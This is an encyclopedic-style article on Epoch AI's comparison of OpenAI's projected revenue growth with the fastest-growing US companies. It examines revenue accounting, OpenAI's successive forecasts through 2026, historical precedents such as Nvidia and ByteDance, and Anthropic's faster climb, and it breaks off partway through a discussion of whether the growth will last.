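# Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's projected revenue growth with the fastest-growing companies in history

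## The article and the revenue projections it examined

On 15 October 2025 Greg Burnham published "OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth", an article that compares the projected growth of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the fastest growth US companies have achieved in the past fifty years. According to press reports, OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from about $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Burnham found no company that had grown that much, that quickly, from a similar size.

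Burnham works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence. The group's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists him as a senior researcher. Its founders wrote a 2022 paper on how much computing power developers use to train AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they set up the organisation after that paper's success because they believed the industry needed more rigor and less hype. The group also does commissioned research for companies, nonprofits and governments.

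The article appeared in Epoch's weekly newsletter, which carries shorter and more opinionated pieces than the group's formal papers. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, these posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. The argument is therefore Burnham's, although it grew out of Epoch's database of AI companies. Using the same database, Epoch AI (2025) calculated that OpenAI's annualized sales rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion by August 2025. Epoch called this growth, a factor of 3.2 a year, one of the fastest rates in corporate history.

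Burnham first notes that OpenAI's annual revenue grew very quickly from under $1 billion to over $10 billion, which is rare, but other companies have done it. He finds no precedent for a rise to $100 billion as fast as the one projected for 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, a news report on the article, he counted seven US companies in fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, the quickest in seven years. He also argues that so much investment now depends on OpenAI's growth that falling short could do damage well outside the company.

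The historical claim and the claim about the stakes could each be true without the other. OpenAI could still meet an unprecedented projection, and the money would be at risk even if a dozen companies had grown faster. But both claims depend on how much revenue OpenAI projected and what kind.

### Two ways to state a year's revenue, and two ways to book a sale

Annual revenue is a company's sales over a calendar or financial year. Annualized revenue, or revenue run rate, is recent sales, often from a single month, scaled up to a full year. The two are about equal when a company's monthly sales are steady.

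OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was far higher than its actual revenue for the year. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained financial documents that put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of the year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, and twelve such months would come to a little under $24 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave an annualized figure of more than $20 billion for 2025, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*.

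Growth alone accounts for the gap between annualized revenue at the end of the year and total revenue for the year. If revenue rises smoothly by a factor g over the year, the total equals the year-end annualized figure multiplied by (1 − 1/g) / ln g. With Epoch's factor of 3.2, the multiplier is 0.59, so annualized revenue of $22 billion at year-end corresponds to a total of about $13 billion. Under the same assumption, annualized revenue passes the year's eventual total in mid-July. This is why reports on OpenAI use "$13 billion" for both its annualized revenue in August 2025 and its total revenue for the year.

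OpenAI's projections are for annual revenue, so if the company reached annualized revenue of $100 billion, that would not mean it had met a $100 billion target. It would probably reach that rate about half a year before the end of a year in which its revenue totaled $100 billion.

A second complication comes from sales through cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet and also resell AI services. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a provider that keeps $20, the AI company can record $100 in revenue and a $20 expense (gross booking) or just $80 in revenue (net booking). It ends up with $80 either way. Citing the accounting professor Francine McKenna, Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain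 partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, but Mills found that the figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's own accounting method. The higher number came from an attempt to give investors a figure comparable with Anthropic's. If the same ratio held later, $100 billion under OpenAI's method would be $140 billion under Anthropic's.

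### OpenAI's projections from 2024 to 2026

The $100 billion figure is older than the plan Burnham examined. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reviewed OpenAI financial documents that set a target of $100 billion for 2029, which would be a hundred times the company's 2023 revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. Sources gave the New York Times the same figure for 2029, according to Ma (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*.

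In early 2025, OpenAI's revenue projection for 2029 rose to about $125 billion. According to Quartz (2025), Bloomberg reported this figure along with a forecast of $29.4 billion for 2026. The Information followed on 23 April with figures that OpenAI had shared with current and potential investors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* gives the yearly projections, including $86 billion for 2028, so the company still expected its first $100 billion year to be 2029.

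By the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had brought that year forward. Its new forecast, again obtained by The Information, was for revenue of $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027 and about $100 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). The Information reported that ChatGPT revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier. Burnham examined the new forecast in October.

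About two weeks after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an earlier year on the BG2 podcast. When the host, the investor Brad Gerstner, mentioned estimates of more than $100 billion in revenue in 2028 or 2029, Altman interjected, "How about '27?" The remark was a quip, and it is hard to know how seriously to take it. Ma reports that in the same episode Altman conceded that revenue could fall short of forecasts if OpenAI did not obtain enough computing capacity. Gerstner also brought up the reported annual revenue of $13 billion, and Altman replied that OpenAI was doing "well more revenue than that". The documents that Zitron later obtained show revenue of $13.07 billion for the year, so Altman was right only if he meant annualized revenue.

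OpenAI revised its revenue projections again in February 2026, mainly raising those for later years. It still expected $30 billion in 2026 and raised its 2027 figure from $60 billion to about $62 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. A person familiar with the matter told Ghaffary that OpenAI now expected more than $280 billion in 2030, up from about $200 billion. The Decoder's 2030 figures for separate lines of business add up to about $282 billion, which is consistent with that projection.

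The Information reported that the increase over the whole period was about 27%. Applying that percentage to the yearly figures from the third quarter of 2025 leaves roughly $305 billion for 2028 and 2029 combined, up from $245 billion. The target for 2028 had therefore probably risen above $100 billion as well.

In April 2026, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI expected to earn $100 billion from advertising alone by 2030, up from $2.5 billion in 2026. This forecast does not directly indicate when the company's total revenue will reach $100 billion.

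In July 2026 OpenAI prepared a presentation for a computing deal, and the Financial Times later obtained its figures. They show projected revenue rising from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

The latest revision was the largest to a near-term forecast. On 1 December 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI expected revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast. In February the company had expected about $62 billion for 2027, so it raised the figure by about 70% in under ten months. Under the new forecast, OpenAI would first reach $100 billion in annual revenue in 2027, the year Altman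 had quipped about and one year earlier than in the plan for which Burnham could find no precedent.

The table gives OpenAI's successive projections of its annual revenue in billions of dollars. A dash marks a year without a reported figure.

| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | – | 100 | – | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 29 | 54 | 86 | 125 | 174 | The Decoder |
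| Third quarter 2025 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 145 | 200 | The Decoder |
| February 2026 | 30 | 62 | – | – | over 280 | The Decoder, Ghaffary |
| July 2026 | 36 | – | – | – | 350 | Stan |
| December 2026 | 35 | 105 | – | – | – | Dina |

OpenAI's revenue projections rose with each revision, except that the 2026 figure fell from $36 billion to $35 billion, a change small enough to be rounding. The projection for 2030 doubled between the spring of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

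OpenAI's short-range forecasts have held up so far. In early 2025 it expected about $13 billion in revenue for that year and booked $13.07 billion. Its forecast of $29 billion for 2026, made at the same time, now looks too low. According to Ma, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan it had shown him. Nadella is not neutral, since Microsoft is a leading investor in OpenAI, but he is one of the few people outside the company who have read its plans. The forecasts for 2028 and beyond, which matter most to Burnham's argument, cannot yet be checked against results.

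All of these numbers except Altman's remark are public only because of leaks. They come from internal documents, presentations to investors and partners, or people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI prepared some of this material for investors and business partners whose backing it wanted, so it had a reason to present an optimistic case. Many of the reports trace back to The Information, so the number of outlets that carried a figure is a poor guide to its reliability. The forecast of $105 billion for 2027 has somewhat better support than most, since the Financial Times also reported that investors had received it.

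## How the historical comparison was made and how far it can be trusted

Burnham searched the past fifty years of US corporate history twice, once for each of two tenfold rises in revenue. OpenAI has already completed the smaller one, from under $1 billion to over $10 billion. Its revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022, according to *An update on AI’s most important number*, a later Epoch newsletter (You and Bye, 2026), and $13 billion in 2025. Burnham found four other companies that had made the same rise in three years: the vaccine maker Moderna, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018), Uber (2014–2017) and Google (2002–2005).

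The companies in the comparison grew for very different reasons. Moderna had a Covid-19 vaccine that governments all wanted at once. Its revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, then fell below $7 billion by 2023. Cheniere opened a plant in Louisiana that chills natural gas into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Its revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 2016 to $5.6 billion in 2017 as new production units started up. Uber took its ride-hailing app into one city after another. Google sold advertisements beside its search results, and Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) calls its rise the previous record for growth without acquisitions. Only Google later passed $100 billion in revenue, and The Decoder noted that Moderna and Cheniere have yet to pass $40 billion.

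Of the seven companies whose revenue grew from $10 billion to $100 billion, Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, and Google took about ten. A later Epoch chart, which Mordi described for an AI news site, also shows Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

Revenue that rises tenfold over N years grows by an average factor of 10^(1/N) a year. That is 26% a year over ten years, 39% over seven and 115% over three. The four companies that reached $10 billion in three years all grew by at least 115% a year, so going from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years means matching that rate at ten times the size. OpenAI's plan requires less, about 97% a year, because it starts from $13 billion.

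### Inflation and the $10 billion line

Burnham's dates do not match the revenue the companies reported at the time. Cheniere had revenue of $8.0 billion in 2018, the year it supposedly passed $10 billion, and $9.7 billion in 2019. Uber's revenue was $7.9 billion in 2017, according to Fortune's *Term Sheet Friday April 12* (2019), and first passed $10 billion in 2018, when it reached $11.3 billion. Google's revenue was only about $6 billion in 2005.

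Converting the figures into 2025 dollars removes the mismatch. US consumer prices rose by roughly 28% from 2018 to 2025, 31% from 2017 and 65% from 2005. After adjustment, Cheniere's revenue becomes $10.2 billion, Uber's $10.4 billion and Google's about $10 billion. Burnham therefore almost certainly adjusted for inflation, although Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database does not. Tesla's place among the seven also fits this reading, since its unadjusted revenue peaked at $97.7 billion in 2024 and had not reached $100 billion by 2025.

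The table shows the larger revenue increase without the adjustment, using figures from each company's annual reports. Years for Apple and Nvidia are financial years.

| Company | First year above $10 billion | First year above $100 billion | Years taken | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2019 | 2025 | 6 | 49% |
| Apple | 2005 | 2011 | 6 | 41% |
| Meta | 2014 | 2021 | 7 | 38% |
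| Amazon | 2006 | 2015 | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 2006 | 2017 | 11 | 24% |
| Tesla | 2017 | not by 2025 | – | – |

Apple had passed $10 billion once before, in 1995, and then shrunk, so the table counts from its second crossing.

In reported dollars, Google and Tesla drop off Burnham's list, and Apple and Nvidia become the fastest at six years. Of the companies that made the smaller climb in three years, only Moderna would still qualify. Using reported dollars therefore changes the lists considerably, but the conclusion still holds because six years is twice as long as OpenAI planned to take.

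Adjusting for inflation is the better choice, since a billion dollars bought much more in 2002 than it does now. It leaves a small mismatch with OpenAI's projection, which is presumably in 2028 dollars. If prices rise by 3% a year, $100 billion in 2028 will be worth about $92 billion in 2025 dollars, slightly below the threshold used for the older companies.

### Nvidia as a precedent

Burnham also checked single years. Among the companies on his chart, only Nvidia doubled its revenue in any year of its climb, and it did so two years in a row from a base of about $28 billion. Nvidia's annual reports show revenue of $27.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, $60.9 billion in the next and $130.5 billion in the one after that, growth factors of 2.26 and 2.14. Nearly all of the second increase came from data-centre products, mostly AI chips. Data-centre sales rose from $47.5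 billion to $115.2 billion, according to Ermut in *Compare AI Revenues Across the Stack*.

Nvidia's recent growth weakens the claim that OpenAI's plan has no precedent. Nvidia's revenue did not double a third time, but it reached $215.9 billion in the year that ended in January 2026, eight times what it had been three years earlier. OpenAI's plan to go from $13 billion to $100 billion in three years requires slightly less growth, a factor of 7.7, from a base half as large.

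Burnham could not have counted this in October 2025, because Nvidia's financial year was not over. His search would still miss it today. It measures growth from when a company's revenue reaches $10 billion, and Nvidia took four years to grow from there to $27 billion before its sales rose sharply. A search for any company that grew more than sevenfold in three years from a base above $10 billion would find it. Nvidia's growth has stayed high since. Its revenue in the quarter reported in May 2026 was $81.6 billion, up 85% on a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Billionaire Hedge Fund Manager* (2026).

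Nvidia's growth may offer OpenAI's investors only limited reassurance. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI and its rivals run on, so its sales and OpenAI's projection depend on the same AI spending. Nvidia's results show that companies will buy AI hardware at this speed, but they are much weaker evidence that customers will pay enough for what the hardware produces. If customers don't, Nvidia's sales could fall after their boom, as Moderna's did.

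### The companies the search leaves out

The restriction to US companies matters most, because it excludes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Burnham mentions the company but does not count it among the seven. According to *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, ByteDance's revenue grew from $1 billion in 2017 to $100 billion in 2023. Even if it passed $10 billion as early as 2018, it took no more than five years to get from there to $100 billion, two fewer than Tesla or Meta needed. ByteDance is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so its figures call for more caution. Still, five years or less, or growth of at least 58% a year, is a better starting point for estimating the fastest known climb.

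Gilead, a US drugmaker that Burnham also mentions, shows a limit of the single-year test. Its revenue more than doubled in 2014, from about $11 billion to $25 billion, after it launched a cure for hepatitis C. Revenue peaked the next year at about $33 billion, then fell as the pool of untreated patients shrank. Gilead and Nvidia both doubled their revenue from a base above $10 billion, but Nvidia is the only US company to have done so and gone on to reach $100 billion.

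The fifty-year window is probably a smaller problem. It leaves out the early oil and car industries and the aircraft makers of the Second World War, some of which grew extremely fast. But few companies of those periods sold close to $100 billion a year, even in today's money, so a longer search would mostly add examples of the smaller revenue increase.

Accounting choices affect the revenue figures of the older companies as well as the AI companies. Uber's customers spent $49.8 billion through its app in 2018, and Uber counted $11.3 billion of that as revenue, leaving out most of what went to drivers. Measured by customer spending, Uber was already about halfway to $100 billion. Burnham compares companies by reported revenue, which is the sensible default, but two companies that each report $10 billion can differ greatly in how much their customers spend.

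It is also unclear which of these companies OpenAI resembles. Moderna and Gilead met a sudden medical need that then faded. The Decoder calls Google the closest software peer, and Google needed the full ten years. But unlike most software firms, OpenAI must secure expensive physical capacity before it can sell more, which makes it a bit like Cheniere. Cheniere's revenue more than quadrupled in 2017 as its plant expanded, then grew by 43% in 2018 and 22% in 2019.

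### What a missing precedent says about probability

Burnham selected the seven companies because they had reached $100 billion, so they cannot be used to estimate OpenAI's chances of doing the same. They show how long success took, but not how often companies fail.

A better comparison group might be the four companies that, like OpenAI, reached $10 billion in three years. None of them reached $100 billion in the next three. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, estimates the chance of success as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and s is the number of successes. With no successes in four cases, the estimate is 1/6, or 17%. Another possible group is the several hundred US companies that have ever passed $10 billion in revenue. With no successes in 300 cases, for example, the estimate is about 0.3%.

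The two estimates differ by a factor of fifty, although both are based on zero successes. Neither deserves much trust. Four cases are too few to rule out even a high chance of success, since four companies with a 50% chance each would all fail one time in sixteen. Three hundred cases allow a much tighter estimate, but most of those companies are insurers, retailers, banks and similar businesses that were growing by a few percent a year when they reached the threshold, while OpenAI was more than tripling. The formula also assumes that every company in the class had the same chance and that their results were independent, and neither assumption holds here.

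The lack of a precedent is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but how low depends on whether size itself slows growth. You and Bye give the usual argument that it does. As a company approaches the size of the largest firms, it runs out of easy technical improvements, and most of its likely customers have already signed up. The older companies fit this pattern. Uber's growth, for instance, had fallen to 26% by 2019. But You and Bye also consider that each new level of AI capability might start another round of adoption. Growth would then depend more on the pace of technical progress than on the company's age and size, and Uber or Google would be a poor guide. A Letter a Day, an investment newsletter, similarly questions whether the history of public companies applies at all to the planned stock market listings of AI companies.

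### Battelle's and FutureSearch's comparisons

Six months before Burnham, the technology journalist John Battelle compared an earlier OpenAI revenue forecast with the best years of Google, Facebook and Apple, and called the forecast a fantasy. In Battelle Media's *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, he calculated that going from under $4 billion in 2024 to $129 billion in 2029 meant growing by more than 100% a year for five years. From 2003 to 2008, Google grew by just over 70% a year, starting from about $1.5 billion, and Apple by 39% a year, from $6.2 billion. Facebook grew by nearly 50% a year over the five years after 2011, from $3.7 billion.

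Battelle's method has one advantage over Burnham's in that it measures growth from wherever each company started, so it does not depend on the $10 billion and $100 billion thresholds. But he picked three companies by hand, and the years he chose for Apple understate how fast it could grow. Over the next three years, Apple grew by more than 40% a year and passed $100 billion. He also left out Nvidia, whose revenue had doubled in each of the two financial years before he wrote. Burnham's wider search is stronger, though both men reached much the same conclusion about the historical record.

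FutureSearch drew a more favourable conclusion from history. It measured how long companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue and found that the time had been falling by roughly 40% a decade. Microsoft took 28 years (1990–2018), Amazon 18 (1997–2015), Google 14 (2003–2017) and ByteDance six. FutureSearch gives Facebook 11 years, although its own dates, 2009 to 2021, make it 12. If the trend continued, OpenAI, which reached $1 billion in 2023, would take about five years and reach $100 billion in 2028, in line with the plan Burnham examined.

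Part of the trend, however, comes from how companies qualified for the list. A company that passed $1 billion in 2017 could appear on a list drawn up in May 2025 only if it had reached $100 billion within eight years. Slower companies of the same age have not reached $100 billion yet and so are missing, while Microsoft had 35 years to qualify. This would make recent climbs look shorter even if companies were growing no faster than before. Inflation has the same effect, since FutureSearch used reported dollars and $100 billion becomes easier to reach each year. Nvidia, which is not on the list, does not fit the trend. It passed $1 billion in its 2002 financial year and took 23 years to reach $100 billion, longer than Amazon, which passed $1 billion earlier.

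FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* used the trend to argue that annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2027 was plausible if AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, brought in about two thirds of it. But its actual forecast, made in May 2025, was far lower, at $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. In an interview for Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch called OpenAI's target for 2029 possible in theory but highly implausible in practice. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion by August 2026, about ten months ahead of FutureSearch's central forecast, so the trend has been the better guide so far, despite its faults.

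## The growth the projection requires and the revenue reported since

To go from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, OpenAI has to almost double its revenue every year. Exact doubling would give $26 billion in 2026, $52 billion in 2027 and $104 billion in 2028. In the plan Burnham examined, growth slows each year, with revenue multiplying by 2.3 in 2026, 2.0 in 2027 and 1.7 in 2028.

That growth would be unprecedented, but it would be a slowdown for OpenAI, whose annualized revenue had been more than tripling every year. This was Burnham's main reason for optimism, since OpenAI could grow much more slowly and still reach $100 billion on time.

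The tripling comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to reported figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue. Epoch compared a model with a constant growth factor to one in which the factor changed once. The second model will always fit at least as well, so Epoch chose between them using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and selects the model with the lower score. The score is k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the best fit.

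The model with a change in growth rate performed better, with the change at the end of 2023. Before then, revenue grew by a factor of 13.8 a year. From then until August 2025, it grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 3.4. Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the trend to 5,000 random resamples of the data.

The table compares the two paths to $100 billion with an extension of Epoch's trend from 2025 revenue, in billions of dollars.

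| Year | Even growth | OpenAI's plan in late 2025 | Growth factor of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2026 | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| 2027 | 51 | 60 | 133 |
| 2028 | 100 | 100 | 426 |

If the trend continued, revenue in 2028 would be more than four times the planned amount. The narrow interval reflects only the scatter of past figures around the line and does not include the chance that growth changes again. Epoch's fit shows that it had already changed once, from 13.8 to 3.2.

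Growth was also less steady than a single factor suggests. The forecaster Wildeford, in *AI is probably not a bubble*, lists annualized revenue of $2 billion in December 2023, $3 billion in June 2024, $5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025. Revenue rose by half in the first six months and doubled in the last six.

In a later fit, Epoch AI measured OpenAI's growth from the date the company first reported $1 billion in revenue and got a slightly higher factor, 3.4. Epoch warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. It also cited reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in 2026.

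### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Growth was weaker in the second quarter, when revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). At that pace, revenue would grow by a factor of 1.9 in a year, slightly less than the plan requires.

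Third-quarter revenue then rose by nearly 50% to about $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the increase to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. It reports that revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, while 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, cites The Information for a factor of 2.6.

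Most of the increase came from businesses. According to 孙, Friar said in an interview that enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had grown by 20%, and each now made up about half of the total. These statements are consistent with the reported totals and imply that enterprise revenue rose from about $2.4 billion to $4.9 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion.

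The three quarters total $22.4 billion. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at about $50 billion through December, the fourth quarter will add $12.5 billion and bring the year to roughly $35 billion, matching OpenAI's December forecast. That is a third more than the $26 billion step and 2.7 times 2025 revenue. OpenAI would have to book less than $4 billion in the fourth quarter to fall short of $26 billion.

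Annualized revenue shows a slowdown that isn't visible in the yearly total. It passed $40 billion in August, about three times its level a year earlier and almost exactly on Epoch's trend. By the end of September it was close to $50 billion, and OpenAI told investors to expect $70 billion or more by year-end, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed from two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. So OpenAI had expected about $62 billion by then. Epoch's trend, extended from August 2025, gives $61 billion for the same date and $68 billion for the end of the year. OpenAI's internal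 targets for late 2026 therefore assumed continued growth at its old rate, even though its budget for the year had reportedly been much more cautious.

The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as the company had hoped, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Forlini also cites growing competition, including from a well-received Google model that was taking market share. Lower prices may have contributed too. On 30 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which, according to 孙, matched the older GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost. A customer who switched would have to buy about five times as much work to spend the same amount.

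OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology" and pointed to its advertising business and new opportunities in cybersecurity. According to 박, annualized revenue from ChatGPT advertising had reached $3 billion. That is only about 6% of the total, so even rapid growth in advertising could not soon make up for weak sales elsewhere.

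Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting change because OpenAI's growth has been uneven. Annualized revenue is also a rough measure. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, based on recent data. Forlini reports that the company declined to explain its method. A figure of "roughly $50 billion" could easily hide a small rise or fall.

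The 2028 target is still within reach from this level. A year's revenue is close to the annualized figure at its midpoint, so OpenAI's annualized revenue must double from $50 billion at the end of November 2026 to $100 billion in the middle of 2028. Doubling in those 19 months takes growth of about 55% a year. If annualized revenue stayed flat through 2027, OpenAI would still bring in about $50 billion that year, almost matching the $52 billion step, but it would then have to make up the growth in 2028.

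Other companies of a similar size have grown as fast as the remaining part of the projected rise requires, even if none has matched the whole rise. Apple's revenue grew about 59% a year, from $42.9 billion in its 2009 financial year to $108.2 billion in 2011, according to its annual reports. Nvidia's second doubling was faster still.

OpenAI's newest forecast is much more demanding. To average $105 billion over 2027 after starting the year at $50 billion, annualized revenue would have to grow by a factor of about 3.8 during the year and end it near $190 billion. That growth would be faster than Epoch's trend and would have to come right after a plateau.

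### The $70 billion report and its correction

On 29 September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and reached almost $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. The next day Bloomberg reported the year-end target of $70 billion, about the level Axios had already reported as current.

Mills attributes the $20 billion gap to gross booking, which counts the money cloud partners keep from each sale and was used to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's. For this to be right, the partners would have to keep a very large share. If they kept 20% of each sale, customers would have to spend $100 billion through them, more than the supposed total of $70 billion. Consumers account for about half of OpenAI's revenue, so even if every business sale went through a partner, the partners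 would have to keep about 44% on average.

Dina reports another explanation, which The Information heard from a person who knew about OpenAI's communications with investors. One investor had made an estimate after Friar said annualized revenue grew 70% from the end of June to the end of September. Applying 70% growth to the $40 billion reported in August gives $68 billion, the earlier figure cited in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). But the $40 billion was for mid-August, when much of the quarter's growth had already happened. It also included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

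A wrong starting point therefore probably explains at least part of the error. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the number to investors, but a source told CNN that it did not come from the company.

Third-quarter revenue supports the correction whichever explanation is right. OpenAI reported about $10 billion for the quarter. If annualized revenue grew smoothly by 70%, from about $29 billion at the start of July to $50 billion at the end of September, revenue for the quarter would be $9.7 billion. The same growth from $41 billion to $70 billion would have produced nearly $14 billion.

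### Anthropic's faster climb

Anthropic has grown much faster than OpenAI. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, about a third of OpenAI's. Willison (2026) collected the company's statements of its annualized revenue, which rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Annualized revenue reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

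Epoch fitted a growth rate of 10x a year to Anthropic's revenue and projected that it would overtake OpenAI's in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI around April, when both companies' revenues were well below that level. April was still within Epoch's 90% interval, which ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from booking revenue gross, however, and it would have overtaken OpenAI later if it had booked revenue net.

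In its US Securities and Exchange Commission filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Some press reports had already put the figure above $100 billion in September, but the filing deserves more trust because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there.

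According to the filing, Anthropic calculates the figure by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, then adding the two. One unusually busy month can therefore raise the figure a great deal. Ehsan estimates that it rose 14% in October alone, from about $71 billion. Anthropic cautions in the filing that outside parties have not verified the number, that holidays can affect it and that it may include payments from customers later found to have broken Anthropic's rules.

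The quarterly results below do not depend on this method. They are in billions of dollars, with growth on the previous quarter in brackets.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Second | 6.7 (18%) | 11.6 (144%) |
| Third | 10.0 (nearly 50%) | 17.0 (47%) |

Wheatley's earlier figure for Anthropic's third quarter, $16.8 billion, came from a private meeting with investors. The filing gives $16.96 billion, 12 times the revenue of the same quarter in 2025. Dina (2026) points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Anthropic's growth slowed sharply from the second quarter to the third. The company warns investors that growth in its annualized revenue will slow further, possibly sharply.

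Anthropic could still break the seven-year record by a wide margin, going from under $5 billion in annual revenue in 2025 to $100 billion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A fourth quarter at the October pace would add about $20 billion and bring the year to roughly $53 billion. For 2027 revenue to reach $100 billion, the company would need to grow by about 37% a year from its October level, much slower than it has grown so far.

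On annualized revenue, Anthropic could pass $100 billion much sooner. Two more months of growth like October's would take it to about $105 billion by the end of 2026, roughly a year after it passed $10 billion. But the older companies' records are for annual revenue, and the earliest Anthropic could confirm passing $100 billion on that measure is early 2028, when it publishes its results for 2027. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is also above $100 billion.

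Anthropic's own forecast looked as bold as OpenAI's but turned out to be far too low. Mordi mentions a reported projection of $70 billion in revenue for 2028, and the company's annualized revenue passed that level around the end of September 2026.

### A temporary surge or growth that does not slow

In their August 2026 update for Epoch, You and Bye combined the two companies' annualized revenue so that customers switching between them would not distort the growth figures. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Growth sped up as revenue increased, whereas the history of large companies would suggest a slowdown.

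You and Bye offer two readings. The first is a temporary surge that began when AI coding agents became good enough for widespread use, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused a similar surge in 2023, when they raised OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tenfold, from tens of millions of dollars to $1 billion. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024, and growth from coding agents could slow in the same way.

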